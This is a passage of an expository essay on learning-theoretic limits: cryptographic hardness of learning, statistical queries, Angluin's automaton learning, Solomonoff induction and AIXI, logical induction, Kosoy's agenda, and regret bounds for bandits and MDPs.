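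These are worst-case results. Pitt and Valiant point out that their proofs use particular distributions, such as the list of dots and lines, and that fast learning may still be possible on more natural ones.

### When no form of answer helps

These results don't apply to a learner that may output any program it can run quickly. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* uses public-key encryption to show that some classes are hard even for learners like this. In public-key encryption, the receiver publishes a procedure for encrypting messages and keeps the decryption key secret.

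A tiny version of RSA, a widely used encryption system, encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after dividing by 33. The number 5 becomes 26, because 125 is three times 33 plus 26. Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out that taking the seventh power and again keeping the remainder reverses the encryption. Dividing 26^7 by 33 leaves a remainder of 5.

An eavesdropper doesn't have the decryption key, but she can encrypt any numbers she chooses. Each encrypted number, paired with its original, is a labeled example of the decryption rule, so she can make as many examples as she likes. If an efficient algorithm could learn the rule from these examples, she could read everyone's messages. With a modulus of 33 she could list every pair in a table, but a real modulus has hundreds of digits, so the table would be too large to make.

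The messages stay secret because an eavesdropper has no fast way to find the decryption rule, even with enough data. A modulus of 400 digits allows at most 10^400 decryption exponents, so by the counting bound about 93,000 examples are enough to single out a rule with an error of at most 1 per cent.

Kearns and Valiant looked for the simplest rules for which this argument works. They found that it covers polynomial-size Boolean formulas, finite automata (machines with a fixed number of internal states that read input one symbol at a time) and constant-depth threshold circuits, which they describe as a form of simplified neural network. An efficient learner for any of these classes could break RSA, even if its predictions were only slightly better than guessing.

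This result assumes that particular number-theoretic problems, such as factoring, are hard. Kearns and Valiant also cite an earlier result that assumes only that one-way functions exist, but it applies to a much larger class, circuits of polynomial size.

### Learners that see only averages

Restricting how the learner can use its data makes it possible to prove lower bounds without unproved assumptions. In Michael Kearns's statistical query model, the learner specifies a tolerance τ and a property of labeled examples, such as the label being equal to the first bit. It receives the probability that a random example has the property, correct to within τ, but never receives individual examples.

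For parity on uniformly random inputs, the answer to that query is exactly one half unless the hidden rule selects only the first bit. Nearly all parities give almost the same answer to any other query too, so each query rules out very few of them.

Blum and colleagues state the bound for any class that contains d nearly uncorrelated rules. To do even slightly better than guessing, a learner must either make at least d^(1/3)/2 queries or use a tolerance no larger than the inverse of that number. For the 2^100 parities, this means about 5 billion queries or a tolerance of one in 5 billion. Estimating a frequency that precisely takes roughly 3 × 10^19 examples.

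The bound applies even when the labels are clean, although elimination then finds the answer in a million steps. Elimination can do this because it combines individual examples, which a statistical query learner can't do. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, also works with averages over examples, but that doesn't settle whether it faces this limit in practice.

Random label noise distorts averages in a predictable way that the learner can correct. Kearns proved that any class efficiently learnable from statistical queries is also efficiently learnable from noisy labels. According to Servedio, most of the standard learning algorithms have versions that use only statistical queries. The converse of Kearns's result is false. The method of Blum and colleagues learns noisy parities in polynomial time when they depend only on roughly the first log n × log log n bits,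 and statistical queries can't efficiently learn these parities.

### Learners that choose their own questions

A learner that isn't limited to random examples can sometimes avoid these limits. With membership queries, for example, it chooses an input and receives the label, which makes noisy parity easy. To find out whether the hidden rule selects a certain bit, the learner queries a random input and the same input with that bit flipped, then compares the labels. Without noise, the labels differ exactly when the rule selects the bit. With a noise rate of 1/4, the comparison is right 62.5 per cent of the time, so about 370 pairs are enough to determine one bit and about 74,000 queries are enough to determine all 100.

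Dana Angluin showed in 1987 that queries also make finite automata learnable in polynomial time. Her learner can make equivalence queries as well, in which it proposes an automaton and either learns that the automaton is correct or receives a counterexample, a string that the automaton classifies incorrectly.

The algorithm finds strings that must lead to different states. Suppose the hidden automaton accepts a string of 0s and 1s when the number of 1s is a multiple of three. Membership queries show that it accepts the empty string and "0" but rejects "1", "10" and "11". Two states are enough to explain these results, so the learner proposes an automaton that accepts only strings with no 1s.

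The counterexample is "111". In the proposed automaton, "1" and "11" lead to the same state. But adding another 1 to each gives "11", which the hidden automaton rejects, and "111", which it accepts, so "1" and "11" must lead to different states. After a few more membership queries, the learner proposes the correct three-state automaton. The whole run takes ten membership queries and two equivalence queries.

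Every counterexample reveals at least one new state, so the number of equivalence queries never exceeds the number of states. The running time is polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

Few teachers could confirm that a proposed automaton is exactly right. As Servedio explains, random examples can replace this confirmation if a small error is acceptable. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, a proposal that agrees with 691 random examples very probably has an error below 1 per cent. Random examples and membership queries together are therefore enough to learn automata efficiently, but under the assumptions of Kearns and Valiant, random examples alone are not. Equivalence queries alone aren't enough either, according to *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples*.

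Queries also don't help with some classes. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* uses encryption systems that stay secure even if an attacker can have messages of her choice decrypted. Such a request is a membership query about the decryption rule. Under the same number-theoretic assumptions as before, Boolean formulas, constant-depth threshold circuits, and finite unions and intersections of automata remain hard to learn with membership queries.

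### What an agent can be expected to learn

Alignment proposals often assume that an agent will learn some fact X, such as what its users want, because its experience contains enough evidence for X. Kosoy adds in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the agent must learn X in a practical amount of time, and noisy parity shows why having enough examples doesn't guarantee this. Designers also need an algorithm that finds X in a practical amount of time, or at least good evidence that the training method will.

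Such an argument has to specify what kind of data the agent gets and what form its answer may take. If people's choices are an error-prone record of their values, the agent may learn much more efficiently by asking well-chosen questions than by only watching. Requiring it to express what it has learned in a form people find convenient could make an easy problem hard, as with three-term formulas. Nobody has shown that learning human values is as hard as learning noisy parity, and the real problem may have structure that makes it much easier.

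The same limits apply to knowledge that developers would prefer a system not to have. A collection of encrypted messages may determine the key, but as far as anyone knows, even a very capable system couldn't efficiently extract it from the messages alone. So a system won't necessarily learn dangerous information just because its training data contains it.

This protection is weaker than it may seem. The theorems concern whole classes of problems, but the secret that matters may be an easy case or, like a 100-bit parity, small enough for a large computer to work out. A system that can run experiments or question people can get more useful data than one that only reads. It might also avoid the learning problem, for example by copying the key from the computer that stores it.

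## How does an ideal reasoner change when computation is limited?

With unlimited computing time, a learner could test every rule in turn, and the hard problems of the last section would no longer be hard. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out how such a learner should predict a sequence of bits. Its hypotheses are all the programs for a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, so they cover every pattern a computer could generate.

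A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^−ℓ, so each extra bit halves the weight. This is a precise version of Occam's razor, the rule that favours simple explanations. The learner discards programs whose output disagrees with the data, adds up the weights of the remaining programs that output each possible next bit, and predicts the bit with the larger total.

Suppose only three programs matter. A 2-bit program prints 0000…, a 3-bit one prints 0101… and a 4-bit one, the true program, prints 01100110…. Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. All three begin with 0. For the second bit, the learner follows the heaviest program and wrongly predicts 0, so it discards that program. For the third bit, it follows the 3-bit program and wrongly predicts 0 again. It discards that program too, which leaves only the true one, and it makes no more mistakes.

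Every mistake removes at least half of the remaining weight, because the learner predicted the outcome with more weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another. The true program keeps its weight of 2^−K, where K is the Kolmogorov complexity of the sequence, the length of the shortest program that prints it. The learner can therefore make at most K mistakes. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives this bound for deterministic sequences.

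Solomonoff's bound for random sources is similar. Let K now be the length of the shortest program that calculates the source's probabilities. The learner's mixture gives every sequence at least 2^−K times its true probability, so the logarithm of the ratio between the two never exceeds K bits. Splitting that logarithm into one term per bit of data and applying a standard inequality gives

expected sum of (learner's probability − true probability)² ≤ (K ln 2)/2.

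For K = 100, the right-hand side is about 34.7, so on average the learner's probability is off by 0.1 or more on at most about 3,470 bits, however long the sequence is.

This is a sample-complexity result, with the complexity of the true source in place of the size of the hypothesis class. If a learner gives 2^100 rules equal weight, each has weight 2^−100, which corresponds to K = 100. K ln 2 is then 69.3, the same as ln|H| in the counting bound. Unlike the counting bound, this result allows an infinite class and doesn't require the bits to be independent draws. Like the PAC bounds, it doesn't determine when the errors occur. The learner may make an error at every step of a sequence shorter than K bits.

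### From prediction to action

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, extends this to environments that respond to actions. An environment ν gives the probability of each series of percepts (observations and rewards) for any series of actions. AIXI mixes all the computable environments,

ξ(percepts | actions) = Σ 2^−K(ν) ν(percepts | actions),

and takes the action with the highest expected future reward under ξ, given that it will keep choosing this way. Later rewards count for less, which keeps the total finite.

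No algorithm can compute these predictions exactly. For example, one short program prints 0, then searches for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and prints 1 if it finds one. To know whether this program's weight counts toward a 1 after the 0, the predictor would have to know whether Goldbach's conjecture is false. Turing proved that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, and deciding whether a program will ever print a given output is just as hard. An algorithm can run all programs for longer and longer and add up their weights as outputs appear, but it has no general way to tell how much weight is still missing.

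Program length also depends on the machine. Any universal machine can run another machine's programs using a translator of fixed length, so changing the machine changes Kolmogorov complexity, and the bound on prediction errors, by at most a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that for a short sequence, one can choose a machine that predicts any desired continuation. This effect fades as data accumulate, and the paper proposes putting existing scientific knowledge before the data so that the sequence is never short.

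Leike and Hutter proved that AIXI has no such protection. For any computable policy π, they construct an environment that matches the ordinary mixture as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. A suitable choice of machine gives this environment most of the weight.

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and expected future reward is scaled to the same range. In one version of the construction, the punishing environment has 10/11 of the weight and the ordinary mixture has 1/11. The expected future reward from departing from π is then at most 1/11, or about 0.09. If the expected future reward from following π is above 0.1, AIXI follows it, whatever policy π is. While it does so, both hypotheses predict the same percepts, so the weights never change and the agent never learns that departing from π would not have been punished.

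Another construction works for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The machine reads m extra bits at the start of every program and uses them to flip the agent's actions. Since every pattern of flips has the same weight, no action affects the expected percepts, so all policies have the same value. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that this machine is unnatural because its shortest program is longer than m bits.

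These results also undermine Shane Legg and Hutter's proposed measure of intelligence, which scores a policy by its expected reward under the mixture. With a different machine, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and any computable policy close to the maximum. One could require the machine to have a short translator on some agreed reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

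A predictor sees the next bit whatever it guessed, so the effect of bad initial weights eventually fades. An agent sees only the results of its own actions, so it may never see the evidence that would correct its bad weights. Extra exploration can reduce this problem, but in some environments exploring itself causes the damage, which is also why AIXI has no regret bound.

### Limits on running time

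AIXItl, Hutter's time-limited version of AIXI, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per decision. That makes it computable, but running them all takes about t × 2^l steps. A limit of l = 100 bits, only about a dozen characters of text, allows 2.5 × 10^30 programs. If each program gets 1,000 steps, a machine doing a billion steps a second would need about 80 million billion years for one decision.

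Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior divides a program's weight by its running time. All the programs that need more than a million steps then have at most a millionth of the total weight together, so ignoring them still gives a good approximation. This also makes the prior computable. But there are still exponentially many fast programs, and going through them one by one is no quicker than before.

Planning can require a lot of computation even after the agent has found the right hypothesis. For example, an environment might show the agent a formula and give a reward when the agent enters an assignment that makes it true. A short, fast program can run this environment, but finding the best action requires solving satisfiability. So limiting the running time of the hypotheses doesn't limit the time needed to plan with them. Kosoy concludes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that resource limits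 of this kind usually produce agents that are computable but still intractable.

### Short descriptions and one-way functions

A quick way to find the shortest fast program for the data might make exhaustive search unnecessary. The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the string x within t(n) steps, where n is the length of x. It is computable, unlike plain Kolmogorov complexity, because one can try every program and stop each at the time limit.

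In *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Liu and Pass (2020) proved that one-way functions, a foundation of cryptography, exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. Here K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string x within t(|x|) steps, and t(n) can be any polynomial that is at least (1 + ε)n for some fixed ε > 0. "Mildly hard" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomized algorithm gets the wrong answer on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of n-bit strings, once n is large enough.

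Roughly estimating K^t is easy for most n-bit strings. Fewer than 2^(n−20) programs are shorter than n − 20 bits, so fewer than one string in a million can be shortened by more than 20 bits, and answering "n" is nearly right almost every time. The hard part is spotting the rare strings with much shorter descriptions. An efficient algorithm that did this even slightly better than the trivial guess would break every one-way function.

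One half of the proof builds a candidate one-way function from the problem of computing K^t. The function takes a number ℓ and a string, runs the first ℓ bits of the string as a program for t steps, and outputs ℓ with the result. Someone who could invert it could find the shortest program that outputs a given x within t steps by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3 and so on until the inversion succeeded. So if the function is easy to invert, K^t is easy to compute for most strings.

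The other half uses pseudorandom generators, which exist if one-way functions do. A generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Its outputs can be described briefly by the seed and the generator's fixed code, whereas random strings hardly ever have short descriptions. An algorithm that computed K^t for every string could therefore distinguish the outputs from random strings. An algorithm that is right on only most strings might fail on these outputs, because they are rare. Liu and Pass therefore had to design a generator whose outputs keep nearly all of the seed's randomness, which makes them too common for such an algorithm to get them all wrong.

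A more direct link to prediction is Impagliazzo and Levin's earlier result that one-way functions exist if and only if universal extrapolation is infeasible. Extrapolation means taking the beginning of a string from a fast random source and producing a continuation with the right probabilities. Suppose f is one-way and one-to-one, and a source repeatedly picks a random x, prints f(x) and then prints x, using a slightly longer x each time. The source has a short program, so Solomonoff's learner makes a limited total error. An efficient predictor would have to invert f in every round to predict x, so it keeps failing for as long as the sequence runs.

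A time limit can also break a rule called symmetry of information. With unlimited time, describing two strings one after the other, using the first to help describe the second, takes about the same number of bits in either order. Suppose f is a one-to-one function that is easy to compute but hard to invert. Then x and f(x) determine each other, but x can't be computed quickly from f(x), so the order matters when time is limited. As *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) recounts, Longpré and Mocas proved that the symmetry fails for time-bounded complexity if one-way functions exist.

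Liu and Pass's theorem concerns uniformly random strings, and the data people care about may be much easier to compress. But if one-way functions exist, no efficient method can match Solomonoff's guarantee on every source that a fast program can produce.

### Probabilities for questions with definite answers

A bounded reasoner is also uncertain about things that an unbounded one would work out. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) gives the example of a friend who sees the licence plate 7614829 and offers odds of 10 to 1 that the number is composite. About 6.3 per cent of numbers around this size are prime. This one is odd, which doubles the chance, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and then by 5/4. The result is about 24 per cent (Kosoy, who rounds earlier, gives 22). A bet on prime breaks even at 9 per cent, so it is a good bet, even though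 the number is in fact composite (271 × 28,099).

Standard probability theory rules out the 24 per cent. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. Any fact of arithmetic follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfectly consistent reasoner is as sure of every such fact as it is of 1 + 1 = 2.

Kosoy's solution is to judge an algorithm on a whole distribution of questions. The algorithm P receives a question x and outputs a probability, and the correct answer is 1 for yes and 0 for no. P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if it runs in polynomial time and, for every other polynomial-time algorithm Q,

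average of (P(x) − answer)² ≤ average of (Q(x) − answer)² + a negligible amount.

For example, one can use any one-way function to build a yes-or-no question about the hidden input that no efficient algorithm answers noticeably better than a coin toss. The optimal estimator always gives a probability of 50 per cent, so its average squared error is 1/4, while an unlimited reasoner's error would be zero.

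Under suitable conditions these estimates behave much like ordinary probabilities. They are well calibrated, so among questions with estimates of about 30 per cent, the answer is yes about 30 per cent of the time. For two events that can't both happen, the sum of the estimates is an optimal estimate of the probability that one or the other happens. The estimates also have counterparts of conditional probability and of the rule for multiplying independent probabilities.

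Proving that an algorithm is optimal is usually hard, because it requires proving that no efficient algorithm does better. Kosoy avoids this difficulty for problems where one can efficiently generate questions together with unbiased estimates of their answers. The estimator generates ℓ⁴ examples, runs every program of up to ℓ bits on them and uses the one with the lowest squared error. This is empirical risk minimization again, with programs as the hypothesis class. For ℓ = 20, the estimator runs about 2 million programs on 160,000 examples. It stays within polynomial time only if ℓ grows very slowly (logarithmically) with the size of the problem. The theorem also uses a different margin of error from the negligible one above.

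### Beliefs as market prices

Kosoy's estimators don't cover a claim such as "there are no odd perfect numbers", which doesn't belong to any obvious distribution and which no fixed amount of checking can settle. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) assigns probabilities to all such sentences at once. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, so a probability of 40 per cent means that anyone can buy or sell the share for 40 cents. Every day, a slow deductive process, such as a program that lists theorems, adds to the set of proved sentences.

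A trader is a strategy for choosing what to buy and sell on day n based on the prices up to that day. Its possible winnings and losses are calculated using every valuation of its shares that is consistent with what has been proved so far. The trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. The logical induction criterion requires that no trader whose strategy can be computed in polynomial time can exploit the market. A reasoner that meets this criterion is called a logical inductor.

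Suppose the price of some sentence kept swinging between less than 40 cents and more than 60. A trader could repeatedly buy one share at the low price and sell it at the high one, gaining at least 20 cents each time and never risking more than one share. A logical inductor can't be exploited this way, so each of its prices must converge. Similarly, if shares in "the nth digit of π is a 7" kept selling for 8 cents, a trader who bought them all would gain about 2 cents per share on average. If traders can't find a pattern in the digits, the price has to approach 10 cents, long before anyone has calculated those digits.

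Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such a reasoner exists by constructing one. Their algorithm lists every polynomial-time trader, gives each a budget and combines them into a single trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On day n, it searches by brute force for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^−n dollars, whatever turns out to be true, so the combined trader's total gain stays below a dollar.

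Such prices exist because traders have to respond smoothly to price changes. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 or above would then profit at every price. If the trader must instead shift gradually from buying to selling, there is some price at which it does neither.

Many desirable properties follow from the criterion alone. In the limit the prices are consistent probabilities, and a sentence gets a price of 0 or 1 only if it can be proved or disproved. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) also states that the limiting prices give every finite bit sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff's prior gives it.

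The criterion has no analogue of sample complexity. No computable function gives a day by which the price of a provable sentence will be within, for example, 10 cents of a dollar. If one did, we could decide whether any given sentence is provable by checking whether its price ever falls below 90 cents after that day. No algorithm can decide provability for a theory rich enough to describe computations.

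### Agents that experiment with programs

Kosoy has four objections to logical induction as a theory of agents. First, logical induction guarantees good beliefs, whereas an agent needs to achieve goals. Second, its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it learns from a fixed list of theorems instead of choosing what to work out, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient. Third, it doesn't address computational feasibility. Fourth, it doesn't use what it has learned to improve the way it learns.

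Garrabrant and colleagues had already conceded much of this, describing their algorithm as impractical and noting that it uses resources inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to reason about. The dispute is therefore more about what to build next than about whether the theorems are sound, and Kosoy allows that logical induction may still have a role.

Her own proposal is the metacognitive agent. Besides acting on the outside world, it can run any program and observe the output, so it learns about computations the same way it learns about everything else. The agent's beliefs about the world can then refer to programs it hasn't fully worked out. For example, "the world is a sample from Solomonoff's prior" is a simple hypothesis in this sense, even though nobody can compute the prior. As the agent learns more about computations, it gets better at working out what the hypothesis predicts.

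This could help in environments where a mistake is permanent. Running a program seldom does irreversible harm, so the agent can experiment freely with computations even when it can't experiment with the world, and use the results to plan. A possible starting point is Angluin's query learning, with "run this program on that input" as the membership query. This is still a research proposal, and it assumes that some class of hypotheses about computations is rich enough to be useful and simple enough to learn.

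### Priors that make planning feasible

The remaining option is to change the hypotheses. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* asks for a "frugal" universal prior, which would have four properties:

- It gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
- It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of its history and of the hypothesis's description.
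- If no mistake is permanent, there is an efficient learning algorithm with a good regret bound.

Solomonoff's prior has the first two properties but not the third. Priors over MDPs with few states can have the last two but usually lack the others. Suppose a model of the world contains 100 objects, each with 10 possible states. The model then has 10^100 joint states, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Standard methods for planning in an MDP, or for learning an unknown one, handle states one by one, so they could never finish.

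The structure of the world can make the description much shorter. If the objects don't affect each other, 100 tables of 10 rows are enough, for a total of 1,000 rows. If each object's next state depends on its own state and those of two neighbours, each table needs 1,000 rows and the whole model needs 100,000. But a short description doesn't guarantee easy planning. A hundred on-off switches and a reward for setting them to make a certain formula true also take little space to describe, and finding the best policy again means solving a satisfiability problem.

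Kosoy is therefore looking for a compositional language that builds complex hypotheses out of simple parts, using only operations that keep planning feasible. AIXI's language, programs for a universal machine, allows any combination. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a much more restricted language, compositional polytope-MDPs, with two operations. One combines parts that run in parallel without interacting, and the other stacks processes that run on different timescales. An agent can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. But regret bounds for learning such models had not yet been proved, and the real world is very different from one whose parts never interact on the same timescale.

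Another candidate, string machines, builds automata from diagrams of connected parts. The unrestricted version can express any program, so it must be restricted enough to make planning feasible without losing too much of that expressiveness. A third, infra-Bayesian logic, combines logic with sets of probability distributions, but in 2023 Kosoy hadn't yet fully defined what its formulas mean.

Kosoy also thinks it plausible that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, already amounts to learning with a frugal universal prior. If so, explaining why deep learning succeeds would be another way to find that prior. She gives this lower priority because many academics already study it and a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable. In her funding application, she still says that CORAL's work on compositional learning might explain how deep learning generalizes and might produce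 rival algorithms with strong guarantees. She hopes this work will show how learners can need exponentially less data and computation.

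## How fast can an agent learn when its actions shape what it sees?

Solomonoff's bound on prediction errors has a simpler version when the hypothesis class H is a finite set of labelling rules. In each round, a learner sees a case, predicts its label and then finds out the correct one. The halving algorithm keeps the rules that fit every label so far and predicts the label most of them give. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the remaining rules, so if the true rule is in H, the algorithm makes at most log₂|H| mistakes, or 20 for a class of about a million rules.

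Like Solomonoff's bound, this one doesn't require independent draws. Even if someone who knows the algorithm picks the hardest cases and puts them in the worst order, the algorithm will make at most 20 mistakes. Agents need guarantees like this because their own actions influence what they see next.

### When the order of the data matters

The threshold rules from earlier, which accept every number up to some cut-off, have a VC dimension of 1, so they are easy to learn from random examples, but they are impossible to learn when an adversary chooses the examples. The adversary first asks about 1/2. If the learner predicts "accept", the adversary answers "reject", which puts the cut-off below 1/2, and asks about 1/4 next. If the learner predicts "reject", the adversary answers "accept" and asks about 3/4. Repeating this always leaves some range of cut-offs that fits all the answers, so the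 learner can be wrong in every round.

If the numbers are random, a learner can accept anything up to the largest number it has seen accepted. It errs only when a new number should be accepted but is larger than all the earlier accepted ones. The chance of this in round t is at most 1/t, so the expected number of errors over a million rounds is at most about 14.4.

Littlestone dimension measures how many mistakes an adversary can force a learner to make. It is defined using trees of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. A class shatters a tree of depth d if, for each of the 2^d possible series of answers, some rule in the class gives exactly those answers. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters, or infinity if there is no deepest one. VC dimension allows only questions that are fixed in advance, so it is never larger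 than Littlestone dimension. For thresholds, the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

If the Littlestone dimension is d, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make d mistakes, and some learner never makes more. That learner divides the surviving rules into two groups by the label they give the current case, and predicts the label of the group with the higher dimension. The groups can't both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the current case would make a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the dimension of the surviving rules by at least one.

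The result for thresholds depends on the cut-offs having unlimited precision. With about a million possible cut-offs, the Littlestone dimension is 20, and no algorithm can guarantee fewer mistakes than the halving algorithm.

### Predictors that run fast

Taking a vote among 2^100 rules is as infeasible as testing them one by one. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) avoids this problem by using a more limited language for describing sequences. A straight-line program builds a sequence by joining pieces it has already built. For example, it can start with 0 and repeatedly append a copy of the sequence so far with the 0s and 1s swapped, which gives 01, then 0110, then 01101001. Twenty doublings produce about a million symbols, but the program needs only about 40 short rules, one for each piece and one for its swapped copy.

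If the smallest such program for a sequence of n symbols has size m, Kosoy's predictor makes at most a constant times m log n mistakes, and its memory use has a similar limit. For the sequence above, the mistake bound grows as (log n)², so going from one million to two million symbols raises it by about 10 per cent.

Kosoy also works out which measures of complexity allow so few mistakes. Suppose there are 2^N sequences of length n with complexity at most m. The halving algorithm makes at most N mistakes on any of them. Conversely, we can reconstruct a sequence from a predictor and a list of its mistakes, with corrections, so a predictor can do well on all of these sequences only if there aren't too many of them. Up to logarithmic factors, a predictor whose mistakes grow in proportion to m exists exactly when N grows no faster than m. This argument ignores computing time, which needs a separate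 analysis for each measure.

In *Stringological sequence prediction III*, Kosoy (2026) finds a possible trade-off between speed and range. For a broad measure from the second paper in the series, there is a predictor that runs in polynomial time and makes few mistakes, but she has no useful limit on its memory. For a narrower measure, there is a predictor that needs very little memory and only slightly more than linear time on highly structured sequences. It is not known whether gaining speed requires giving up range.

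In the post announcing *Stringological sequence prediction I*, Kosoy says the most serious criticism of her agenda is the gap between theory and practical algorithms. The agenda's earlier models were either toy models or, like AIXI, infeasible to run. The paper's new predictors handle only deterministic sequences, but she plans to extend them to agents that seek reward.

### Exploration and regret

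The multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown average payoffs, is the simplest problem in which an agent sees only the results of its own actions. It is an MDP with a single state.

For an agent that receives rewards r₁, r₂ and so on, regret after T steps is

Regret(T) = Tρ* − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T),

where ρ* is the highest long-run average reward that any policy achieves in the true environment. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step approaches zero.

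Suppose one machine pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another pays 1 with probability 0.5. An agent tries each once, then always plays whichever has the higher average so far. With probability 0.2, the better machine pays nothing on its first play and the worse one pays 1. The better machine's average then stays at zero, so the agent never goes back to it and, over a million steps, earns about 100,000 less than it would have by playing the better machine.

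This agent exploits what it has learned but doesn't explore. If it first played each machine 1,000 times, it would lose about 100 units of reward, and by Hoeffding's inequality it would then have less than a one in 20,000 chance of picking the wrong machine. Its expected regret over the million steps would be below 105.

The right amount of exploration depends on the gap g between the machines' average payoffs, which the agent doesn't know. Detecting the gap takes roughly 1/g² plays. If g is about 1/√T, then T steps are barely enough, and an agent that can't tell the machines apart may lose g on every step, or about √T in total. So the best bound on total loss that holds for every gap grows as √T, or as √(kT) for k machines.

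An agent can come close to this by being optimistic. For each machine, it calculates the highest average payoff that the data still make plausible, and it plays the machine where this estimate is highest. If that machine is good, the agent earns well, and if not, further plays soon bring the estimate down.

### Bounds for Markov decision processes

Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) apply optimism to MDPs in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, UCRL2, records the rewards and next states that follow each action in each state. It then works out which MDPs are still plausible, picks the one in which an agent could get the most reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It computes a new policy whenever the number of times it has tried some action in some state doubles.

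A bad choice in an MDP can leave the agent in a bad state, so regret depends on how long it takes to get out. Jaksch and colleagues measure this by the diameter D. For every pair of states, some policy gets from the first to the second in the shortest average time, and D is the longest of these times. The robot with the good battery has D = 5, the average time it takes to drain the battery by always working fast.

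For any MDP with S states, A actions and diameter D, and rewards between 0 and 1, UCRL2's regret is with probability at least 1 − δ no more than

34 DS √(AT ln(T/δ)).

The lower bound concerns the worst case. For every algorithm, there is an MDP with these values of S, A and D on which its expected regret is at least

0.015 √(DSAT),

provided that S and A are at least 10, D is at least 20 log_A S, and T is at least DSA.

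With S = A = 10, D = 20 and δ = 0.001, the upper bound after a trillion steps is about 126 billion units of lost reward, or 0.13 per step. The lower bound is about 671,000, less than a millionth per step. The upper bound is useless for the first 14 billion steps because it exceeds the most any agent could lose. Most of the gap between the two bounds comes from the constants, which nobody tried to make realistic. D and S contribute a factor of √(DS), about 14 here.

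Later work narrows this gap. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves an upper bound of order √(DΓSAT), up to logarithmic factors, where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow a single action. For MDPs that restart after a fixed number of steps, *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) proves an upper bound that matches the lower bound up to a logarithmic factor when T is large enough.

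The diameter can exaggerate the difficulty. If the robot's battery went flat only once in 1,000 fast steps, D would be 1,000, even though a flat battery would still set the robot back only one step. The bias span, which measures how much the agent's total reward depends on its starting state, would stay below 1. Jaksch and colleagues describe a regret bound by Bartlett and Tewari that uses a quantity of this kind, but the agent gets the full benefit only if it knows a limit on that quantity in advance.

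The diameter is also infinite if some part of the world never returns to an earlier state, even a part the agent can't affect. Predictors don't have this problem. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* therefore proposes dividing the world into a background the agent can't influence, such as the weather, and a foreground it can, and measuring the diameter of the foreground alone. The foreground's diameter would still need to be finite, since an infinite one can mean that some mistakes are permanent.

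### Why a good average is not enough

UCRL2's guarantee holds in every MDP of a given size and diameter. A Bayes-optimal agent is guaranteed only the best average result under its prior, and it can do badly in an environment it considers unlikely.

Suppose the robot that doesn't know which battery it has gives the good battery a probability of only 1 in 10,000 and has 1,000 steps to work. With the weak battery, a fast step earns 0.3 more than a slow one but has a 50 per cent chance of making the robot lose a later step worth at least 0.7, so on average it leaves the robot at least 0.05 worse off. Discovering a good battery would gain the robot at most the 133 units from the earlier example, which are worth only 0.013 at those odds. The Bayes-optimal robot therefore works slowly until the last step, when a flat battery no longer matters. Its average regret is tiny, but if it has the good battery,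 it misses out on nearly all of the 133 units.

In Kosoy's account of knowledge, such a robot hasn't learned which battery it has. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives two more arguments for wanting a guarantee in each environment. The first is that people observe only one universe, which probably isn't among the agent's hypotheses, so good average performance over those hypotheses doesn't explain why the agent would do well in our universe. The second is that evolution selected humans for tasks like gathering berries and running away from lions, yet they can also write code and design rockets. Kosoy takes this as a hint that intelligent agents satisfy some broader guarantee, though the new tasks may have more in common with the old ones than is obvious.

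A bound on average regret gives a weak bound for each environment. Expected regret against the best policy for the same number of steps is never negative, so the regret in an environment with prior probability w can't exceed the average divided by w. For the robot, this bound is 0.0133 divided by 1/10,000, or 133. Under a simplicity prior, an environment that takes K bits to describe has a prior probability of about 2^−K, so its bound is about 2^K times the average, or about a billion times for K = 30.

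### Substitutes for VC dimension

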